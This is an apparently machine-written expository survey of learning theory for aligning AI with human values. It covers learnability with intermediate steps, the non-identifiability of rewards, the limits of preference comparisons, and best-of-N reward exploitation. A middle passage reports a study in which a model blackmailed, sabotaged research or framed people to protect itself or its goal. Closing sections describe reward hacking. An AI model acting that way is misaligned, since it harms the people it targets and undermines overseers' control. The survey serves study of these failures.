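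In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient update if it receives the true intermediate parities. They made the task easier by building in a fixed function that turns two bits into their parity, so the network only has to learn which bits to combine. In a harder version, the network builds each step on its own earlier results, although training still compares every step with the correct value. It can then learn the parity in a few updates, but it needs extra data to detect unreliable results and blank out whatever depends on them.

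Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* how many fewer examples a learner needs when it sees the intermediate steps. They assume that one fixed rule produces every step, and that the learner knows a class of VC dimension d that contains the rule. With T steps, a learner that sees only the final answer may need a number of examples proportional to Td. If it also sees the steps, a number proportional to d log T is enough. For a thousand steps, the factor multiplying d falls from 1,000 to about 10.

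The saving in computation can be even larger. Joshi and colleagues studied a machine that repeatedly applies a rule of the same kind as rule A, a weighted sum compared with a threshold, to the last d bits of its own output. A standard method finds suitable weights in polynomial time if the learner sees every step. When only the final bit is visible, no efficient learner can beat guessing by any fixed margin, under an assumption that follows from the hardness of breaking RSA. So under that assumption, even a process that only adds up considerations at each step can be infeasible to learn from outcomes alone.

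In all these theorems, the steps come from someone who already knows the target, and they are all correct.

### Practice on easier cases

Developers who cannot supply intermediate steps can sometimes start with easier versions of the problem, an approach called curriculum learning. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, tried this approach on the kind of number generator that scientists use in simulations. The generator keeps a hidden number s. At each step it replaces s with the remainder of as + c after division by m, then outputs a scrambled version of s with half as many bits. The transformer saw a sequence of outputs and had to predict the next one, for values of a and c not used in training.

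For m = 2¹⁶, the model predicted almost perfectly after seeing 128 outputs. The number of outputs it needed for 90% accuracy was about half the square root of m, or 1,024 for the largest generator tested (m = 2²²).

Once m reached 2²⁰, training on the target generator alone no longer worked. After 75,000 steps, the network got only 4% of predictions right, even when given 639 earlier outputs. A network that started from weights learned on m = 2¹⁸ skipped the long plateau and became far more accurate. It did better still when a small share of the training sequences, falling from 1% to zero, came from the smaller generator. What the network learned about small generators carried over because it had grouped numbers by the pattern of zeros in their binary form, and these patterns stay useful as m grows.

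This experiment does not threaten cryptography. The generators only have to pass statistical tests, and in 2020 cryptographers published an attack on a full-size version that works if the attacker knows the multiplier a. The default generator in NumPy, a popular software library, has m = 2¹²⁸, so a transformer would need about nine billion billion outputs to predict it if the square-root pattern continued.

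With a secure generator, curriculum learning would not help. Anyone can run such a generator's program with short keys, so a learner could produce its own easier examples. But that learner would still be a fast algorithm, and the proof about rule C covers all fast algorithms. Easier examples can help gradient descent find something that another fast method could have found. True steps for the actual key, by contrast, contain information that the learner could not feasibly have computed.

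Another approach is to reveal only part of each solution. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it succeeds with probability pⁿ, so it rarely earns a reward on long problems. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) gave the model part of a correct solution and had it complete the rest. They hid more of the solution when the model did well on that problem and revealed more when it struggled.

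They tested this on a chain of 16 parities. At each step, the model writes down any bit, followed by the parity of that bit, an input bit and the previous parity. Random guessing gets the whole chain right once in 65,536 attempts. Given 1,024 example solutions, a language model with 1 billion weights learned the task this way in fewer than 700 rounds of training. A model that first imitated the solutions and then went through ordinary reinforcement learning never earned more than 0.1 out of 1, the reward for using the right format. An earlier method, which mixes revealed parts of every length instead of going from easy to hard, took more than 16,000 rounds to reach a reward of 0.8.

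The gains on school mathematics were smaller. A model with 3 billion weights solved 49.2% of problems made by joining two word problems when it was trained with gradually hidden solutions, compared with 42.7% when it was trained by imitation and then ordinary reinforcement learning. The method did not help on problems that the models could already solve. It also requires a correct solution to every training problem and a way to check the model's final answers, and moral questions often lack both.

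### Questions the learner chooses

Amani and colleagues suggest that their method works partly because the model is exposed to the effect of changing a single bit. If it writes a different free bit and everything before that bit stays the same, the next parity changes too. A learner that can choose its questions can make such comparisons deliberately. For rule B, it can ask about 100 acts, each with exactly one of the features, and the six acts that people call wrong reveal the relevant features.

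This approach also works when people make mistakes. Suppose 10% of verdicts are wrong at random. The learner can take random acts and ask about each one with and without a given feature. The two verdicts will differ in 82% of pairs if the feature is relevant and in 18% if it isn't, so about 45 pairs per feature are enough, however many features matter. Learning a noisy parity of many features from random examples, by contrast, is so hard that cryptographers base encryption schemes on it. Chosen questions also make finite automata learnable, although these are among Kearns and Valiant's hard targets for random examples. Dana Angluin published a fast method in 1987.

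Letting the learner choose its questions does not help with rule C, since the proof already allows for this. Chosen questions are also useful only if people can answer them. People cannot easily imagine an act that breaks a promise and has no other notable feature, and changing one detail of a story tends to change others. Still, an AI system in conversation can ask whether an act would have been wrong if the other person had agreed to it, and the answer shows fairly directly what consent contributes.

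### Reasons in the data about values

People publish reasons as well as verdicts. When a criminal court goes through the elements of an offence one by one, its findings are close to a list of running verdicts. Laws state conditions in advance, and legal commentaries compare cases that differ in one respect. Everyday explanations are less complete. "It was wrong because he lied to her" names a relevant feature but leaves much unstated, for instance that he wasn't lying to keep her surprise party secret. In the toy case, though, naming the relevant features was enough to remove most of the difficulty.

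Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether reasons help in practice. They placed Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could protect itself or advance its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of conversations:

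| Training conversations | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning too | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of cases with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude wrote the training data. For the set of cases resembling the test, Kutasov and colleagues kept about 10,000 conversations, all ones in which the model resisted the temptation. To get a second set with ethical reasoning, they added an instruction, such as to be open about what it was doing and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instruction before training. The model did the right thing in both sets but explained why more often in the second.

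In the advice conversations, the user rather than the model faces the dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

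Training on cases like the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but did not improve results on separate automated audits for misbehaviour, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits, despite training on far less data. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did.

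Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on ordinary-looking documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the texts were not about situations like the test. In a related experiment, models trained on constitution documents kept their lead through later reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that training on 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems choosing well, and their reasons for doing so, did not meaningfully improve results on realistic tests.

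The results suggest that reasons help a model apply what it has learned to new situations, but the experiment is not a clean test of the theorems. The answers with reasoning may have been better in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues only hypothesize that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning. The model had also been trained on a great deal of moral discussion before the experiment, so the new training may have taught it to use moral knowledge it already had. Because a machine wrote the reasons to fit a document, the experiment can't show how useful people's own reasons would be.

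### When the stated reasons are false

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, their explanations do not record the steps that led to the verdict, and the theorems about learning from true intermediate steps do not apply.

The damage depends on how the reasons are false. Random mistakes do little harm. Suppose each running verdict in rule B has a 10% chance of being wrong. The next relevant feature still matches the changes in the running verdict at least 82% of the time, while an irrelevant one matches about half the time. About 220 acts are then enough to find all six features, compared with 16 when the steps are correct. The learner has to look for the best match rather than an exact one, because no rule would fit every recorded step.

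Systematic omissions are more serious. Suppose one of the six features is the offender's social class, and nobody admits that it matters. People write down five correct running verdicts and then give a final verdict that doesn't follow from them. A learner that copied their stated reasoning would get the final verdict right only half the time. But a learner that compared the reasons with the verdicts would notice the mismatch, and if it could also see the offenders' class, it would find that class explains the difference. The incomplete reasons would still have revealed the other five features.

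An explanation that someone makes up to fit a verdict is harder to detect, because it always agrees with the verdict. But it is likely to fail on new cases, and the learner can choose questions that test it. If a woman says a joke was wrong because it hurt her brother, the learner can ask about the same joke told when he wasn't there and would never hear of it. If she still calls it wrong, the hurt was at most part of the explanation.

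Reasons that people think of after making a judgment can influence later judgments. A judge may decide a case on a hunch and find the argument later, but other courts will follow the published argument. The woman might change her mind about the joke if she couldn't defend her verdict. If the target is the judgment that people would reach after reflection, the reasons they accept or reject are evidence about it, even if those reasons did not produce their first verdict.

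## What choices and comparisons cannot reveal about values

Unlimited data and computing time would not solve the problem of identifiability. A learner that can predict everything a person will do may still fail to identify what she values, just as perfect predictions of the tea drinker's orders did not reveal his motive.

A woman thinks she ought to visit her father but stays at home most weekends. She may value rest more than the visits and be getting what she wants, or she may value the visits more but be tired by Saturday and put them off. An AI system meant to help her would need to know which explanation is true, because it should leave her alone in the first case but might offer to book her train in the second.

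### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person's policy π, the rule for what she does in every situation, as the result of two hidden parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p, which includes her biases and bad habits as well as her rationality, turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer adds no information.

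Every reward function then fits her behaviour. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Nobody would take such a planner seriously, and the usual way to exclude contrived explanations is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work either. They describe three contrived pairs, shown here for a weekend on which the woman stays at home:

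| Planner | Reward for staying | Reward for visiting | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | She wants exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | She dislikes everything she does |

In the sensible explanation, she values the visits, and her planner usually picks the best action but gives in to tiredness. A fourth pair reverses the sign of every reward and has a planner that reverses the signs back before it plans. Her behaviour stays the same, but in this pair she dreads seeing her father. If −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair fits whenever the original does.

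An AI system that could not rule out any reward function would have no safe way to act. Its regret is how much worse its action turns out, by the true reward, than the best one available. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that for any policy the system follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. For example, suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other −1, and the system does not know which is which. Choosing the wrong action gives a regret of 2, and tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1, whichever action is the good one.

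### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so the simplest pair is the one with the shortest program. In the simplest pair that fits the woman's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three contrived pairs. For the greedy pair, those lines define a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. If the extra lines take at most c bits, every contrived pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair. Likewise, the reversed pair's complexity is within c bits of the original's.

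Like any description length, c depends on the language. In a specially designed language, the digit 0 could stand for the true planner and reward, while every rival took millions of digits. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "c-reasonable" languages, in which these operations never add more than c bits, and they leave it to intuition how small c should be. This restriction weakens the result less than it may seem to, because finding a maximum takes only a short loop in any ordinary language, and changing a sign takes even less code. Someone would already have to know the woman's values to design a language that favoured the true pair so strongly.

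A more serious weakness is that an explanation can be close to the simplest and still get far less weight. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, a pair 100 bits longer than another gets about 10³⁰ times less weight. So if the true pair were the shortest way to produce the behaviour, Occam's razor could still select it over the three contrived ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much longer. It must contain the size of every bias and account for details that the contrived pairs can leave out, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, which suggests that behaviour alone does not settle that question.

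These arguments show that the true pair of planner and reward is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated, so its shortest explanation may be too. If a brain contains something like goals and a separate process for pursuing them, describing both might be the most compact way to describe what the person does. Similarly, physicists reasonably expect their laws to be shorter than a list of everything that ever happens, but it is much less clear that a brain divides neatly into a planner and a reward.

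Even if it does, simplicity cannot exclude the reversed pair. The two descriptions differ by little more than a few minus signs, and which one is shorter may depend on whether the language they are written in has a built-in command for finding a maximum or a minimum. Economists usually describe people as maximizing utility, while engineers often have machines minimize cost, but these differ only in notation.

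Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Including computing time does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three contrived pairs but allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

### The assumptions people make about one another

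People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Some of these assumptions are very weak. Assuming that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random rules out the reversed and anti-greedy pairs, and assuming that they want something and sometimes fail to get it rules out the other two. Ruling out the many subtler alternatives requires more detailed assumptions about human error.

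Economists have long made such assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that fix the planner in advance by assuming that people maximize their expected reward over time, apart from random influences that the observer does not see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even then, behaviour determines the reward only up to an amount that depends on the person's situation. For example, if a traveller's reward included a loan of ten points on arriving in Paris, which she repaid with interest on leaving, none of her choices would change. Researchers remove this ambiguity by convention, such as by setting the reward of one action to zero.

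These assumptions have proved useful. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour and used them to predict the effects of a lower tax on new cars, even though Denmark had always taxed new cars heavily. They also describe a Google Maps model that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But drivers know their routes and have little reason to keep choosing badly for years. The assumption of rationality is least safe for conduct that people regret, such as addiction or neglecting a parent, which is also where a mistake about their values would matter most.

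Rawat and Rust contrast these methods with imitation, which copies what people do without assuming that they are rational. A perfect imitator of the woman would stay at home on the same weekends she does. It would need no theory of her values, but it would not show whether she would be better off with a reminder to visit. Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs make the same predictions about everything she will do, in new situations as well as familiar ones, and differ only in what they imply is good for her.

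Their argument therefore applies only to some versions of "human values". If the target is people's verdicts on described acts, as in the toy rules, a learner that predicts the verdicts has learned the target. The argument does apply if the target is the reward behind people's behaviour, or if someone asks which of their verdicts are mistaken.

### Differences that judges overlook

When developers learn from comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula takes the place of the planner. It treats a vote of 55 to 45 as a sign that two answers are almost equally good. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that one answer may instead be much better, but the judges did not notice why. For example, one of two well-written investment plans might contain a disastrous mistake in its last table.

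In Xing's model, the log odds of a vote for the first answer are

ℓ = η + βΔ.

Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of votes for to votes against, so an even vote gives 0. Δ is how much better the judges would find the first answer if they considered everything relevant. β measures how much of that difference gets their attention, and η is a default preference, such as one for longer answers. A small difference with full attention (Δ = 0.2, β = 1) gives the first answer 55% of the vote. A difference twenty times as large with little attention (Δ = 4, β = 0.05) also gives 55%, so the reward model learns the same small advantage for the first answer in both cases.

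If the judges' defaults are unknown, any set of scores fits any votes, just as any reward fits any behaviour. If the judges have no defaults and are at least somewhat attentive, the majority votes show which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much.

Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when every majority is right. In Xing's example, three items A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Judges find it easy to compare B with C but hard to compare A with either. With one choice of numbers, the votes are as follows:

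| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Vote for the better item | Vote the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 58.3% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead over C should equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, which is 0.6. In the votes it is only 0.1, so no scores fit and training finds a compromise. Give C a score of 0, and call the other scores a and b. With equally many votes on each pair and log odds this small, training approximately minimizes

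(a − b − 0.1)² + (a − 0.1)² + (b − 0.5)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 0.2 and 2b − a = 0.4, so a is about 0.27 and b about 0.33. The fitted scores rank B first, although A is the best item and won both of its votes. B's easy win over C raised B's score too far. More votes of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Xing found the same reversal with votes of about 60%, 60% and 88%. A model that predicted each pair separately, without giving the items scores, would avoid this reversal.

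Lack of attention also increases the number of votes needed. Suppose there are no defaults and two answers differ by δ. To find out which is better with a chance of error of at most α, the number of votes must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²).

With α = 0.05 and δ = 1, at least 4 votes are needed if β = 1, at least 324 if β = 0.1, and at least 32,400 if β = 0.01. A simple majority vote needs about three times as many. If β = 0, no number of votes is enough. Since making judges ten times as attentive reduces the number of votes needed by a factor of about 100, giving them more time may be better than hiring more judges.

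Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The best-fitting scores for the models could not explain 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. By chance alone, the unexplained share would average 2.5% and would exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty.

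The excess is real but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Xing also notes that combining votes from different people on different prompts can create the same pattern, so the test does not show that inattention caused it. A good fit would not show that the judges had noticed everything important, either. If they always preferred confident answers, the scores would fit perfectly, because confidence would add to each model's score.

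### Knowing the order but not the strength

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) assumes an unlimited number of error-free comparisons. Even then, and even if judges overlook nothing, a comparison shows only which of two answers is better. A system that has to choose one way of answering many requests also needs to know how much better it is.

In their model, a language model has already learned various strategies, and post-training determines which one it uses for each request. It can't tell all requests apart, so it sometimes has to use the same strategy for several. Suppose three people ask what it thinks of their poems, and it cannot tell what kind of answer each person needs. The utilities below follow the pattern of an example by Zhao and colleagues:

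| Person | Blunt answer | Flattering answer | Tactful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |

The tactful answer has the highest total, but the blunt one beats each alternative by two votes to one. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard training on comparisons amounts to a Borda count, which here gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. The blunt answer gets 4 points, the tactful one 3 and the flattering one 2.

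If the third person valued the tactful answer at only 0.05, its total would be 1.85 and the blunt answer would be best. But all three people would rank the answers as before, so no algorithm given only comparisons can choose correctly in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models that face far more kinds of request than the number of strategies they have or the number of kinds they can tell apart. For any such model and any training algorithm, there are utilities for which the trained model does worse than the best achievable by a factor on the order of √k, where k is the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, that is about tenfold, ignoring constants. This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that human values resemble it.

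If votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they can show how much better one answer is than another, because a larger difference in value should produce a more lopsided vote. But it is hard to check whether votes follow the formula. Zhao and colleagues consider a variant in which an answer worth 2 beats an answer worth 1 two times out of three, and they prove that the loss under this variant can grow in proportion to k.

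A few ratings remove most of the problem. Zhao and colleagues cite a method that keeps the loss within a constant factor, however large k is, with a number of ratings proportional to only (log k)². But the ratings have to mean the same thing from one request to the next. If one person's 7 out of 10 means the same as another's 9, adding their ratings together brings the problem back.

### Preferences that go in a circle

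The poem example had a best answer by total utility, but a group's majority preferences may not identify a best answer. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle.

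*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are no ties, a score that always ranks the majority's choice higher exists exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For three answers, the paper estimates that about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. If people rank the answers at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This also holds if some answers are more popular than others, within fixed limits.

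People do not rank answers at random, and almost everyone prefers a helpful answer to an insult. A cycle in a long list may also be harmless, as in Liu and colleagues' example where three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them all. In their random models, though, such an overall winner becomes unlikely as the list grows. With three judges, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n answers.

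An alternative called Nash learning does not use scores. A model learns how likely people are to prefer any one answer to another, and training then looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats. In the three-person cycle, that mixture gives each answer a third of the time. The method represents the majority's preferences correctly, but it does not find the group's favourite, because majority voting does not define one. Ratings could break the tie if people agreed to add them up, but that would be a decision about how to combine people's preferences, which more data about the three people could not settle.

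### Options that a person cannot rank

Even one person's values may leave two options unranked. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better, but they were not equally good either. If they had been, a slight improvement to one would have decided it, but learning that he could contribute a little more to the war would presumably not have settled his choice. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

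A reward function cannot represent incommensurable options, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Another method scores each goal separately and keeps every option that no alternative beats on all goals. As Wang points out, this doesn't distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones either. It may even keep both options when the choice between them is obvious, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake does better on one goal.

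A forced choice between two options cannot show that they are incommensurable, because a person with no preference still has to pick one. Asking her about slightly improved versions of the options can reveal this. A learner could then represent her values with several scores and treat one option as better only if all the scores agree. Wang also explores using an ensemble of models to identify hard choices.

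A minority of philosophers hold that one option is always better or the two are equal, and that the person choosing just does not know which. Wang disagrees and argues that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating and forming a new preference. If Wang is right, the student had no preference until he deliberated, and data from before then could at best help predict his decision.

### What response times, learning and explanations add

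How long people take to choose gives some information about how strong their preference is. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while a single response time carried 0.035 bits, so estimating the difference from response times would still take many trials.

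Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) proved in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that response times can help a simple transformer infer a new person's reward function from her comparisons. Without response times, the transformer can fail even with unlimited examples. This limit applies to a particular one-layer network. Under the paper's assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could infer the reward from the choices alone.

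Response times are unlikely to reveal differences that people do not notice. A judge who missed the mistake in the investment plan would probably take as long to choose as she would if the two plans were equally good. We would learn that she prefers the other plan only if someone pointed out the mistake to her or gave her the time and expertise to find it.

Watching people while they are still learning what they like can also help, as Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues show in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). They first consider a person whose average loss, compared with always choosing her best option, shrinks towards zero. She might watch only thrillers from the first day. An observer cannot tell whether she likes only thrillers or likes all films equally, but can still recommend whatever she chose last and do almost as well as she does.

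An observer can learn more from a person who sometimes chooses things she likes less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider someone who chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its estimated value, and whose estimates become accurate over time. If she eventually picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the observer can infer that she values thrillers more than comedies by ln 2, or 0.69, and comedies more than documentaries by ln 3, or 1.10. The scale of these differences depends on how consistently she chooses, which the observer has to know. The differences also depend on an assumption about how she makes mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to this method.

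Explanations can help where behaviour is completely ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which the same action fits two exactly opposite rewards. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want his money and judge from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the winning pair.

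If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only by knowing what the program's variables stood for. Reading a human brain that way is much harder, so it is easier to ask her. If Alice says she thought Bob was bluffing, she probably wanted the money. Accepting her answer means assuming that she is honest and understands her own motives. Her words are also behaviour, and a sufficiently contrived planner could explain them too. Still, people rely on such answers every day and can check them against what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards.

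## Why a low average error may not be enough

Even if the data identify the target and a learner approximates it well, a PAC guarantee covers only the learner's average error on the training distribution. The learner may still fail badly on one kind of case, or when cases come from a different distribution.

A system that answers a million requests with a 1% error rate gives 10,000 wrong answers. These may be spread evenly across all kinds of request or concentrated in one kind. If 10,000 of the requests come from people in a medical emergency, the system could get all of those wrong and everything else right, and its average error would still be 1%. A random test of 10,000 requests would include about 100 emergencies, so a developer who checked those separately would notice the problem. Rarer kinds of request are easier to miss. If a kind makes up one request in 100,000, the same test has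 only about a 10% chance of including one, and a test would need about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance.

The more dangerous of two systems can even have the lower average error. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains this with self-driving cars. Developers can train a car to predict the path a human driver takes, with a loss of −ln p if the model gave that path probability p. On a wide road, drivers differ in how far left or right they keep, so a model can always improve its predictions a little. In a rare hazard, a model that gives equal probability to hitting an obstacle and going round it has a loss of only ln 2, or 0.69. If one scene in 100,000 contains such a hazard, this adds 0.000007 to the average loss. If the same model gained 0.001 on ordinary roads, it would score better overall than a model that predicted the hazards correctly but lacked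 that gain, although it would hit half of the obstacles if it acted on its own predictions.

### Limits that must hold in every case

In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) point out that averages can also hide failures when there are several requirements. An assistant might be inaccurate with half of its users and rude to the other half. Its average accuracy and politeness could both be acceptable, even though no user got an answer that was both accurate and polite.

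They study learners that must instead keep a loss below some limit in every possible case. Since a finite sample can't include every case, they accept a learner that stays within the limit in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases. Its result must also be close to the best possible when the limit is met in every case. This can be hard even when the learner must find only a single number.

One of the paper's examples works like a school kitchen that wants to use as much of an ingredient as possible, up to an amount of 1, without exceeding any child's tolerance. Some children tolerate almost none, so the right amount is 0. The learner sees the tolerances of N children and picks the lowest. If tolerances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it will pick about 0.001 after seeing 1,000 children. But if very low tolerances are rarer, with only a share e^(−1/x) of children tolerating less than x, it will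 pick about 0.14 after 1,000 children and still about 0.07 after a million. In both cases, only about one child in N tolerates less than the chosen amount, so the error rates are similar, but in the second case the most sensitive children get far more than they can tolerate.

Boero and colleagues give each case a weight that reflects how much its limit affects the best achievable result, relative to how often the case occurs. A very large weight means that the case matters a lot and seldom appears in a sample. If the weights stay below some bound, the optimal value of the dual, a closely related problem, can be learned about as fast as in ordinary learning. Developers can impose such a bound, which amounts to letting the learner break a few limits for a fixed penalty. The learner will tend to break the limits for rare and demanding cases, and with human values these may be the cases people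 care about most.

### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Errors do more damage when a system uses a learned reward to choose its actions. Suppose 99% of a language model's possible answers to a prompt are worth 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% are harmful and worth 0, but the reward model scores them 1. The reward model is wrong about only one random answer in a hundred, but a system that chooses the highest-scoring of all possible answers will choose a harmful one.

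In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose 1% of the answers it generates are harmful but the reward model mistakenly scores them above all the harmless ones. The system then returns a harmful answer 1% of the time with one candidate, about 10% with ten, 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500. The reward model is equally accurate in each case, but a larger set of candidates is more likely to include an answer it scores wrongly.

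Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how the average error of a reward model relates to regret, measured here against some better way of answering. Let e² be the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. If N is large enough, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

C ln(1/e) / N + e√N.

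The number C measures how rarely the base model gives the answers we want. If the better way of answering is to pick at random from the best 4% of the base model's answers, C is 25. As N grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, and the second term rises because they are also more likely to include one with an inflated score. Huang and colleagues show that regret can grow this way. Even with the best choice of N, regret shrinks only as fast as e^(2/3) in the worst case, so a typical error of 0.001 can lead to a regret of about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

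No method that sees only the base model and the reward model can avoid the problem entirely. For any such method, there is a case in which the regret is at least e√C/4. With e = 0.1 and C = 25, this bound is 0.125, which is more than the reward model's typical error.

Huang and colleagues also found a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit. It is "pessimistic" in that it distrusts high scores for answers the base model would rarely give. It chooses each answer with probability

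(base model's probability) × max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability can therefore rise only in proportion to its score, and a rare answer with an inflated score can't take over. In the example above, with β = 0.1, the system returns a harmful answer about 6% of the time, however many candidates it generates. That is still six times the base model's rate. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the pessimistic method kept its gains. The best value of β depends on C and e, however, and developers may not know either.

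Another weakness of reward models that learn from comparisons is that they can predict the votes well and still get the scores badly wrong, as Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) show in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. Suppose answer A beats answer C in 99% of votes, and B beats C in 98%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A should then beat B in 67% of votes. A trained model that puts A's share against C at 99.99% predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time (the paper gives 96%, which doesn't match the formula). A model that puts A's share at 98.01% predicts an even split. Each model is off by only about one percentage point on the votes it learned from, yet their estimates of A's lead over C differ by 5.3 points of score. This sensitivity is greatest for nearly unanimous preferences, which probably include many judgments about serious harm.

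### How much optimization a learned reward can support

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when the learned reward correlates with the true reward as long as the system behaves like the base policy, but optimizing the learned reward earns less true reward than the base policy does. In one example, average speed correlates with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic, but a policy optimized for average speed did worse than typical human drivers.

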